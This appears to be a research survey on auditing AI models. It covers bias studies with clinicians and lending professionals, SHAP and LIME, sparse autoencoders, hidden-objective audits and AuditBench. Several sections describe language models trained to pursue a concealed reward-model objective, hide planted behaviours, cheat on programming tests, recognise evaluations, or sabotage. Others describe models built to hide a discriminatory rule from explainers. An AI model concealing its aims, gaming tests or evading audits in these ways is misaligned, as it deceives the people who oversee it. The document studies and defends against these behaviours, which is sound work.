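A trial run in 2022 and early 2023 with 457 clinicians in 13 American states tested how a biased AI model affects diagnoses, with and without image explanations. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, using case notes, chest X-rays and, in most cases, an AI model's predictions. Without AI they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when they also saw image explanations. The difference between the two falls was not statistically significant.

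The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But the clinicians were diagnosing a patient and had not been asked to audit the model. An auditor looking at many such images might have seen the pattern.

The participants closest to compliance staff were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked them to make 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, some had advice from a model that used gender and nationality, and some had advice from a model that did not.

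The researchers warned the professionals with the discriminatory model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them which kinds of applicant it favored. Plus and minus signs, based on LIME, showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. Yet these professionals were as likely to follow the model's advice as those with the fairer model.

The professionals did not follow either model very closely. Even when a model's output clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This was still enough to change the outcome, since professionals working alone slightly favoured women, those with the fairer model favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory model favoured men.

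Money may explain part of this. The researchers paid participants according to how well a chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned more by following either model. Participants also had no way to reject the model as a whole. The researchers later interviewed 13 of them, who saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. So participants may have failed to act on the bias mainly because they lacked a reason or a rule for doing so.

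In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 23 data scientists use SHAP to explore records of the Titanic's passengers. Novices let the plots guide them, while experts started with hypotheses and used the plots selectively. The novices scored slightly higher on questions about the model, 81% against 74%, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. The study did not involve a biased model, so it cannot show which approach finds more faults. An auditor could combine the two approaches by writing down suspicions first and then going through all the plots.

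### When explanations did make bias easier to see

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The survey used a loan model that approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Each participant saw seven scenarios, all with the same kind of explanation chart. One scenario compared a man and a woman who were identical in everything but sex, and only one of them got the loan.

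People understood the model best when a chart directly showed the size and direction of each feature's effect, as SHAP and LIME charts do. They understood it much less well when they had to work out these effects from graphs of how the output changed with each feature. With those graphs, they also perceived the least bias and trusted the model most.

Kaufman and colleagues tested whether the charts caused the difference by adding explicit values to them and changing nothing else. Comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations, perceived bias rose by 0.22 and trust fell by 0.26. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. With a fairer model, perceived bias fell and trust rose, so people were not suspicious of every model they understood.

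Another comparison supports the bar exam result. Two displays both showed how much each feature counted, but the one with extra graphs lowered perceived bias by 0.27 standard deviations and raised trust by 0.20 compared with the stripped-down one. Comprehension hardly changed. Extra material can therefore make an explanation less effective at revealing bias, even when the evidence of bias is still shown.

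These participants had an easier task than most auditors. Sex was one of only five features shown, and some people called even the fairer model discriminatory because they saw sex or age among its inputs. They would have had no such hint from a chart that listed postcode instead. In the blinded study of dog-breed models, where the shortcut was less familiar, participants rejected the faulty model only if they had a warning as well as an explanation.

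Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, report that explanations of an AI's fairness made people's own decisions fairer. They asked 48 people to grant or deny parole alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. They generated both the advice and the charts artificially, so the experiment did not test whether people can detect real bias. They measured fairness by the gap between the shares of Black and white candidates each person denied parole, regardless of which group was denied more often.

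The average gap fell from 27 percentage points to 14, but the number of decisions also changed. People made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and a gap based on few decisions is larger by chance. Someone who tossed a coin for every candidate, with *n* candidates of each race, would have an average gap of

$$\binom{2n}{n}\Big/\,4^n$$

| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap observed | Average gap from coin tosses |
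|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| AI advice | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation they ran beforehand that the unequal numbers would not distort the results. The match with coin tosses suggests that the numbers did distort them, and the apparent gain in fairness may be entirely due to the design. The chart also made no significant difference to how often people agreed with the AI.

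### What an auditor needs in order to reject a model

The people in the bar exam experiment lacked the few facts that would have settled the matter. An audit report on that model could be very short:

| Information | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Predicted pass rate for each combination of race and sex | 0% for Black men, 100% for everyone else |
| Accuracy of a trivial alternative | Passing everyone is right more often |
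| Predictions for pairs that differ only in race | Every Black man would pass if his record said "white" |
| Attributions for candidates who failed | Only race and sex have any effect |

The rows of the pass-rate table need to combine race and sex. The model rejects every Black man and passes everyone else, so if 500 of 10,000 male candidates are Black, it passes 95% of men and 100% of women. A table by sex alone would show only this modest gap.

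Group results and explanations are also more useful together. The pass rates show who is losing out, and the paired predictions and attributions show that the model's use of race is the cause. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, written for medical AI, similarly recommends combining global explanations with group fairness measures and examining the model's correct and incorrect predictions separately.

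The profiles of similar candidates showed how those candidates actually did in the exam, which made the model look reasonable because most people pass. Showing the model's predictions instead could have made the profiles useful, because a reader might have seen that the model predicted a Black man would fail and a white man with the same grades would pass.

The report should put these facts first and move background, such as the size of the dataset, to an appendix. It should also state the fidelity of any explanation, because readers do not reliably notice when it is low. Having readers predict what the model will do in a few new cases is a better check of their understanding than asking whether they understood.

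Most models will be harder to judge than this one. A lender's model might approve 80% of one group and 74% of another, and part of that gap might reflect real differences in income. The auditor needs the error rates for each group and a limit, set before the audit, on how large a gap is acceptable. The auditor should also state in the report who has the authority to stop the model's use. The professionals in Italy and Germany knew that their model could discriminate, but they had no limit to apply and no power to reject the model.

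## Auditing language models through their internal features

The bar exam model has two possible outputs and a handful of inputs, so a table of pass rates is enough to show how it behaves. A language model can accept and return any text. Its auditor might want to know whether it flatters users, favours one country in policy questions or pursues an aim that its developers did not intend.

Attributing an answer to input words often doesn't explain why a language model gave it. Suppose someone asks a model for a three-ingredient omelette recipe and the answer includes chocolate. Integrated gradients could score each word of the request for its effect on the word "chocolate", and might give "recipe" the highest score. That score could be accurate and still fail to identify the cause, because the model learned to add chocolate during training and nothing in the request mentions it. To find such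 causes, researchers examine what happens inside the model between the request and the answer.

### Sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, each layer turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called an activation. The raw list means nothing to a reader. A sparse autoencoder rewrites it as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. *BLOCK-EM*, a paper on preventing harmful behaviour in language models, *BLOCK-EM* (2026), describes the two parts. An encoder turns the activation *h* into a strength *z* for each pattern, which is never negative and usually zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the patterns *d*:

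$$h \approx \sum_k z_k d_k$$

Training looks for patterns that make the reconstruction accurate while keeping few of them active. A common version minimises

$$\Bigl\|h - \sum_k z_k d_k\Bigr\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k$$

where a larger *λ* favours fewer active patterns. Suppose an activation is just (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation equals three of the first pattern plus four of the second, with total strength 7. It also equals five of the third pattern alone, with total strength 5, so the autoencoder prefers that description.

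Researchers also call these patterns features, but "internal features" is a clearer name because they are not inputs. To label one, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common. An auditor can then list the internal features active at any word, or search the labels for a topic such as deception. The labels are only interpretations, and the dictionary may lack concepts that were rare in the text used to train the autoencoder.

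### The hidden-objective audit

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained an objective into a model and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to find it. The objective was to give answers that reward models would rate highly, even when those ratings were mistaken. Reward models score a language model's answers during training.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how one version of the model was trained. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal the reason. To solve the audit, the auditor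 had to discover that the model's odd habits exploited what it had learned about reward models' errors; noticing a habit such as adding chocolate was not enough.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people who know the answer cannot repeat the audit blind. AI agents can start afresh each time, so in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to an agent that could question the model, search its training data and inspect its internal features. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts and often fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

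It is unclear whether the internal features added anything that a search of the training data would have missed. Bricken and colleagues considered both tools key to success. But the agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the audited model and failed with one trained on data without the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that the autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data.

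A repeat of the audit used a newer agent and an autoencoder trained only on general text. The autoencoder did not reliably help the agent, whether or not the agent could also search the training data. The agent found internal features for individual habits, such as including chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses one language model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Agents with an NLA could identify the hidden objective without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools had not done reliably. In a typical success, the agent got the audited model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions linking the choice to known reward-model biases.

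This is the best evidence from the hidden-objective audit that internal tools can add something beyond questioning and data search, but it has limits. The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already been trained on the invented study, even though the text used to train it as an NLA did not include the study. The output of an NLA applied at a later layer contained no mention of reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the old rules undervalued it. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, but mainly helped them connect a habit to its cause.

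Searching the training data alone could be enough if the agent searched the right part. Agents limited to data from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents with data from every stage did worse because they expected the fault to come from later training and searched there first.

### What an explanation is worth to an ideal auditor

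An auditor may fail with a tool because it showed too little or because the auditor missed what it showed. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) separates these possibilities by calculating how much an explanation could help an ideal auditor, who knows exactly how often each explanation appears in each situation and always chooses the best action.

For example, an auditor has to say whether a model's training data included toxic comments, which is true of half of all models. Without more information, any answer is right half the time. The auditor now sees the label of the model's most active internal feature. The label is "insults" for 80% of models trained on toxic comments and 30% of the others:

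| Label shown | Toxic training data | Clean training data | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Insults" | 40% of models | 15% of models | Toxic |
| Something else | 10% of models | 35% of models | Clean |

The best answers are right for 40% + 35% = 75% of models, so the explanation is worth 25 percentage points. In general, its value is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_v\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s) \mid v\bigr]\Bigr] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\bigr]$$

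where *v* is the explanation, *a* the auditor's answer, *s* the truth and *u* the score for giving that answer when that is the truth.

The same explanation can be useless in another setting. If only 10% of models have toxic training data, the label "insults" might appear on models with toxic data (8% of all models) and on models with clean data (27% of all models). The best answer is then "clean" whatever the label, so the explanation does not improve on the 90% accuracy of always answering "clean".

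An explanation's value depends on the decision it is meant to improve, and so also on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose missing a toxic model is as bad as ten false alarms. Without the explanation, the auditor should call every model toxic, which produces 90 false alarms per 100 models. With it, the auditor can call a model toxic only when the label is "insults", which produces 27 false alarms and two missed models, equivalent to 47 false alarms.

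Guo and colleagues applied this method to two small language models, one trained with toxic comments and one without. Each explanation showed the one to five most important internal features for a given text. The explanations' value to the ideal auditor rose up to three features and then levelled off. With three features, the explanation alone supplied about 96% of the available value.

In this test, another language model stood in for a human auditor. Giving it one or two features did not improve its accuracy. Three features improved it by 2 percentage points, four by 3 points and five by 4 points. The fourth and fifth features helped even though they added almost nothing for the ideal auditor, which suggests that the simulated auditor had missed some of the information in the first three.

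The plateau at three features is a result for this task and does not establish how many features to display in general. Telling two known models apart takes much less information than finding an unknown objective. The ideal auditor also knows how the explanations for clean and toxic models differ, which a real auditor with one unfamiliar model does not.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from an input and an output cannot help an ideal decision-maker who already has both. This makes sense for a doctor judging a patient, since a saliency map adds no new facts to the X-ray. An auditor, however, is judging the model. The same text can activate different internal features in two models, so an explanation may reveal something about the model that the text and a single answer do not.

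### AuditBench

Better tools for inspecting a model's internals have sometimes helped auditors find more planted faults, but not reliably. *AuditBench*, released in February 2026, tests this on 56 versions of a language model. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and was trained not to admit the behaviour.

An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and most sets added one other tool. The agent made ten predictions at the end of each investigation, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. This standard is generous, since a real auditor would still have to work out which of the ten was right.

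With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best additions needed no access to the model's internals. In each, a second language model wrote many varied prompts and collected the results:

| Addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing passages of plain text | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening words are supplied | 51.6% |

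Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model. The internal tools' overall results depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. They made almost no difference on comparable models that had learned from example conversations, and they lowered the rate by nearly 4 percentage points on models trained more strongly against admitting the behaviour. One tool, which alters a model's activations to encourage honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models falsely admitted to faults.

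The sparse autoencoder helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, whose labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of government. But the agent found it in 15 of 16 attempts by supplying the opening words of the model's answers, so the autoencoder was not necessary.

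The agent also missed useful clues. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only handled the test cases. The autoencoder displayed internal features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which pointed to programming tasks, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for this kind of cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. It matches the gap between the ideal and simulated auditors in the toxic-comment test.

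*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for language models with planted clinical biases. All three internal tools helped an auditing agent find biases about race, but one tool, which alters activations, lowered the agent's score by 0.21 for biases about age. The agent's success by questioning alone depended strongly on how often a model mentioned its bias. These results are the closest to a medical audit, although the researchers planted the biases.

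### When attribution to inputs works better

Attribution to inputs can work better than internal features for identifying which inputs matter. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model received ten named fields, such as colour and horsepower, and followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them.

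An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one internal tool, and tried to work out the rule. The researchers measured how well that rule predicted further decisions, and how well it identified the right fields on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the averages for models that had no training in explaining themselves:

| Tool | Decisions predicted | Score for finding the fields |
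|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 73.6 |
| Relevance patching, a refined form of attribution | 79.7% | 78.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing, which follows connections between internal features | 73.3% | 60.2 |

The gain in finding relevant fields was much larger than the gain in predicting decisions, because prediction also required the exact rule, such as the horsepower above which the model outputs yes. Zhong and colleagues found that gradient scores largely reflected whether a field affected the decision, but the autoencoder's output did not distinguish relevant fields from irrelevant ones. An internal feature for "red car" can be active because the text mentions a red car, even if colour does not affect the model's decision.

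Asking the model for its reasons worked best when it had learned to explain itself truthfully, with 81.8% of decisions predicted. When it had learned to give false reasons, the figure was 73.1%, slightly lower than with no explanation. Internal tools are most useful when a model gives false reasons, but only the attribution methods helped consistently in that case.

### Faults that nobody planted

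A fault that researchers plant may leave clearer traces than one that arises in ordinary training. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore collected unexpected behaviours that models already had. In one case, a model misread a short program that picked random numbers. Given the values 10 and 2, the program returned numbers from 2 to 11, but the model said 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" in the program had apparently misled the model, since it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

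For each behaviour, an AI auditor read the conversation and predicted whether a given edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. Some auditors could also use a sparse autoencoder, an NLA, or an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations). None of these tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 predictions about one model, the change in AUC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across tools and settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero.

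This negative result carries extra weight because three of the paper's four authors had helped develop NLAs and the fourth had led the work on activation oracles. They suggest that planted faults are easier to find because a planted objective can appear in the activations as a subject the conversation never raised, such as reward models during a request for a recipe. In the random-number case, everything relevant was already in the conversation. A tool could report that the model was processing "max" and "min" and describing a range, but the auditor also needed to know that one caused the other. NLA descriptions explicitly stated such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

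The test is limited because an auditor who can query the model can try the edit and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a full investigation by such experiments costs about $1 to $2. Internal tools are most needed for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether the model treated a conversation as a test. Failure on the easier questions is a reason to trust the tools less on the harder ones, though it does not prove that they fail there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, also concludes that current internal tools do not clearly help auditing agents.

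### System cards

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, has about 25 pages on how the model's internal activations changed during training and whether they indicated that the model recognised tests. If a model can tell tests from ordinary use, its good behaviour in tests may not carry over.

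In 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview that included a broad alignment assessment. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the company's methods, explains that Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder with internal features labelled "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". They used gradient attribution to identify which features affected the model's behaviour. An active feature does not by itself show that the model is doing what the label describes, since "security bypass" could be active while a model explains how to prevent one.

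Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. For a later analysis, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random words or word parts from each answer and flagged the answer if any of the NLA's descriptions referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of answers in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests.

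Nobody can check these figures against a known answer, so the researchers instead rewrote the test questions to look more realistic. The share of flagged answers fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations they tried. This supports using NLAs to compare evaluations, but a rate of 20% does not mean the model recognised a fifth of the tests. On one evaluation, the NLA method flagged fewer answers than a check of the model's own words. NLAs also invent details, so the researchers trust themes more when they recur across neighbouring words.

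The Opus 4.6 audit also helped researchers trace an ordinary fault, in which an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. They could then confirm the explanation from the data, which is much stronger evidence than the descriptions alone.

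To test whether the faulty data could have been identified without the NLA, Karvonen and colleagues gave two older language models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. One model named the faulty data within its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six of ten. The correct explanation was therefore not hard to think of, although the NLA may have saved the researchers time by pointing to it.

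A system card describes a single audit, so it cannot show how many faults the auditors would have found with fewer tools. Tests with planted faults can at least show whether a company's audit works as a whole. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a person and an auditing agent five models, three of which Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company. The auditors identified all three and did not flag the two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and the test did not measure how much internal tools contributed to the result.

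## Models built to hide a feature from SHAP and LIME

Unlike the saboteurs in Anthropic's test, a company facing an audit might design its model to hide something. SHAP and LIME are vulnerable to this because they test a model on artificial inputs, such as a defendant's record with some of its values replaced. If the model behaves differently on artificial records than on real ones, the explanation doesn't describe how it treats real cases. The model can then base its decisions on race while the explanation shows that race hardly matters. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* with models that decided real cases by race or sex, but whose explanations mostly ranked a harmless feature first.

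### Comparing behaviour on real and artificial inputs

A model of this kind has to treat real and artificial inputs differently, so an auditor can look for the difference. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, propose a test that needs only black-box access and a collection of real cases. It has five steps:

1. Submit the real cases to the model and record its decisions. Set a tenth of the cases aside.
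2. Score how well each decision on the cases set aside fits the decisions on similar real cases.
3. Generate the artificial inputs that SHAP or LIME would use for those cases, and score the model's decisions on them in the same way.
4. Compare the two sets of scores. If the artificial inputs score much lower, flag the model.
5. To repair an explanation, discard the artificial inputs with low scores, generate replacements until there are enough, and compute the explanation again.

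The score in steps 2 and 3 uses the 15 most similar real cases. Some of these neighbours received the same decision as the case in question and some received the other one. If *d*ₛₐₘₑ is the distance to the farthest neighbour with the same decision and *d*ₒₜₕₑᵣ the distance to the farthest with the other decision, the score is

$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

With distances of 2 and 6, for example, the score is 6/8 = 0.75. It is 1 if all 15 neighbours got the same decision and 0 if none did. When a model decides real cases by race and artificial ones by something else, many artificial inputs score lower because their real neighbours got a different decision. The comparison in step 4 amounts to subtracting the average score of the artificial inputs from that of the real ones.

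Carmichael and Scheirer tried the test on three datasets. COMPAS covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, and takes its name from a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. German Credit covers borrowers, and Communities and Crime combines census and police figures for American communities. The researchers wrote simple rules to serve as the models and did not use the commercial tool. One rule labelled every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. The others relied on a borrower's sex and on a community's share of white residents.

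Each rule had an open version and one or two versions that concealed it behind harmless decoy features. These are the gaps between real and artificial inputs:

| Dataset | Method | Open version | Concealed versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German Credit | LIME | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| German Credit | SHAP | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 |
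| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

With SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 separates the concealed versions from the open ones. With LIME, only a threshold between 0.11 and 0.12 does. That range is too narrow to rely on, since the gaps typically varied by 0.01 or 0.02 between repeated trials. Carmichael and Scheirer also found the workable thresholds using models whose status they knew, which an auditor with one unfamiliar model can't do.

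SHAP is easier to defend because its artificial inputs are more realistic. It replaces some of a record's values with values from typical cases, while LIME adds random noise, which often produces records unlike any real person's. Even a model that wasn't built to hide a feature may behave oddly on such records, so LIME's gaps are well above zero for the open versions too.

Realistic inputs also make concealment harder. The models distinguished LIME's inputs from real ones with 99% accuracy, but SHAP's with only 71% to 85%. When a model misclassifies a real person as an artificial input, it applies the harmless rule to that person. On German Credit, the model built to deceive SHAP departed from its discriminatory rule for 17% of real borrowers. A company hiding a feature from SHAP may therefore have to apply its discriminatory rule to fewer people.

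The repair in step 5 mostly worked. Carmichael and Scheirer scored each explanation by how highly it ranked the features that the model used. With SHAP on German Credit, the score was 0.24 for the open version, 0.12 for the concealed version and 0.27 after the repair. With LIME on COMPAS and two decoys, the corresponding scores were 0.31, 0.10 and 0.31, and race again appeared among the top features after the repair. The repair was less effective for LIME on Communities and Crime with one decoy, where it moved the racial feature into second place more often but not into first. The test in step 4 still flagged that model.

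The auditor does not need many real cases. On COMPAS, the scoring worked almost as well with a tenth of the data. The number of queries is a bigger obstacle, because the results stabilized only with more than about 1,000 artificial inputs per case. That many queries could alert the company, so Carmichael and Scheirer advise spreading them out. They did not test a company that conceals its rule only some of the time, which would be harder to catch. In August 2026, other researchers reported that manipulation introduced during training had evaded the mismatch test.

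### Restricting SHAP to realistic inputs

An auditor could instead stop asking about unrealistic cases altogether. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a version of SHAP that does this. It replaces the missing values as interventional removal does, but averages only over the combinations that fall in a set *Z* of realistic inputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in Z\bigr]$$

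Here *do* means that the method sets the features in *S* to the patient's or applicant's values without inferring anything about the other features. The impossible patient whose body mass index contradicted their height and weight would drop out of the average, so the model's output for such a patient would no longer affect the explanation.

Taufiq and colleagues discard inputs that are unrealistic, whereas the repair by Carmichael and Scheirer discards inputs on which the model's decision looks out of place. Taufiq and colleagues' method needs a second model to estimate which inputs are realistic, and a mistake by that model can let misleading answers back into the explanation.

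Conditional removal also keeps to realistic inputs, but it can credit a feature that the model ignores. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) shows that it can also be manipulated by changing a model's behaviour only on rare inputs. This works because conditional removal averages over people who share a feature value. If that value is unusual, inputs that are rare in the population can be common among those people.

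The same paper proposes multiplying the model's output by how common the input is, so that rare inputs count for little. Taufiq and colleagues found a serious flaw in this remedy. Suppose two features are independent and normally distributed, and the model's output is exp(*x₁*²/2), which depends only on the first. Multiplying by the density gives

$$e^{x_1^2/2} \cdot \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-x_2^2/2}$$

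The explanation gives the first feature zero and credits the second feature, which the model never uses. An auditor looking for a hidden feature would be worse off with this explanation than with ordinary SHAP.

Another repair uses minimal sufficient sets, which Huang and Marques-Silva used to criticise Shapley values. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) ranks features by the minimal sufficient sets they belong to. On a model built to deceive SHAP, this method ranked race first in at least 86% of cases, compared with 41.6% for SHAP. On the credit models, it ranked gender first in more than 87% of cases, while SHAP and LIME never did.

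### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) combine SHAP and LIME in *SHLIME*, hoping that each will compensate for the other's weakness. They had first repeated the earlier COMPAS experiment with models that varied in how well they recognised artificial inputs, as measured by F1 score (1 is perfect). SHAP's explanations became misleading at an F1 of about 0.5 and gradually got worse, while LIME's became misleading abruptly at about 0.75.

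SHLIME multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. Its explanation accuracy on COMPAS stayed above 0.8 until the model's F1 score for recognising the explainer's inputs reached about 0.75, and then declined more gradually than LIME's. It therefore helps most against models that recognise those inputs poorly. The models in Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments recognised LIME's inputs almost perfectly, which suggests that a capable developer's model would be well past the point where SHLIME starts to fail.

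If the model hides race from SHAP completely, race gets a SHAP value of zero, and multiplying that by the LIME value gives zero however large the LIME value is. If both values are negative, the product is positive, so the auditor can no longer tell from it whether the feature raised or lowered the score. An auditor could instead read the two explanations side by side and investigate any feature that either ranks highly.

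Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested SHLIME only against models built to deceive SHAP alone or LIME alone. Nobody knows how well it would work against a model built to deceive the combination.

### Explaining decisions the model has already made

A model that discriminates has to do so in its decisions about real people. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, published in August 2026, use only those decisions and send the model no artificial inputs. Their method learns a number for every value of every feature, so that adding up the numbers for any subset *J* of the features predicts the model's output as well as possible:

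$$C(x) \approx F\Bigl(\sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j) + G\Bigr)$$

*C(x)* is the model's output for person *x*, *f_j* gives the number for feature *j*, and *G* is the starting guess before anything is known about the person. For yes-or-no decisions, *F* turns the sum into a probability. During training, the method repeatedly leaves out random features, so each number has to be useful even when others are missing. The feature with the largest number, ignoring minus signs, counts as the most important for that person.

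For the rule that labels every African American defendant high-risk, knowing a defendant's race settles the prediction and knowing the decoy's value does not help at all. Rawal and colleagues tested the method on the same three datasets, with models built to deceive either LIME or SHAP. The table shows how often each method ranked the hidden feature first:

| Dataset and hidden feature | Decoys | LIME | Rule of Thumb, same model | SHAP | Rule of Thumb, same model |
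|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 1 | 0% | 100% | 1.9% | 100% |
| COMPAS, race | 2 | 0.3% | 100% | 35.0% | 100% |
| German Credit, gender | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Communities and Crime, race | 1 | 0% | 89.5% | 4.0% | 90.5% |
| Communities and Crime, race | 2 | 0% | 91.0% | 1.0% | 90.0% |

SHAP's failure is less complete than the table suggests. On COMPAS with one decoy, race ranked second in 55% of SHAP's explanations and third in another 20%. An auditor who read only the top-ranked feature would clear the model, but checking the top three would reveal race in about three quarters of the explanations.

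Rule of Thumb scored 100% on an easy test, in which a single feature determined every real decision. It did slightly worse on Communities and Crime, probably because other census figures closely track a community's racial make-up. A realistic lending model would combine many correlated features, and Rawal and colleagues did not test whether a hidden feature would still stand out.

Rule of Thumb has a large practical advantage in that it needs no extra queries, while SHAP needs about 500 per explanation by default and LIME 5,000. Rawal and colleagues point out that Article 74(12) of the EU's AI Act gives regulators access to a high-risk system's datasets but normally doesn't let them feed it new inputs. An auditor can also add a characteristic to the analysis that the model never receives. In one experiment, a language model selected résumés for an IT job. The researchers added each candidate's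 race, gender and politics to the analysis and found that these had negligible value for predicting the model's decisions.

A high rank means only that a feature predicts the decisions. If a lender uses postcode and postcode correlates with race, Rule of Thumb may rank race highly even though the model does not receive it. This helps find proxies, but it does not prove that race caused any decision. Rawal and colleagues do not claim that it does.

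A low rank can also be misleading. Suppose a lender approves only men under 40 and women over 40, and has equal numbers of applicants in all four groups of sex and age. Half of each sex and half of each age group get loans, so neither feature alone predicts the decision. Rule of Thumb's best numbers for both are therefore zero, yet changing any applicant's sex would reverse the decision. Ordinary SHAP would assign each feature 0.25 for an approval. Rule of Thumb misses a dependence here that SHAP would show, although it resists one kind of concealment.

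### Telling manipulation from ordinary instability

Explanations can mislead even when no one is trying to deceive. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (November 2026) reviews evidence that SHAP values shift when developers make routine choices such as grouping ages into bands. LIME's results depend on which random samples it draws, and different explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also warns that LIME explanations can vary greatly, and finds SHAP more stable in a comparison on synthetic data.

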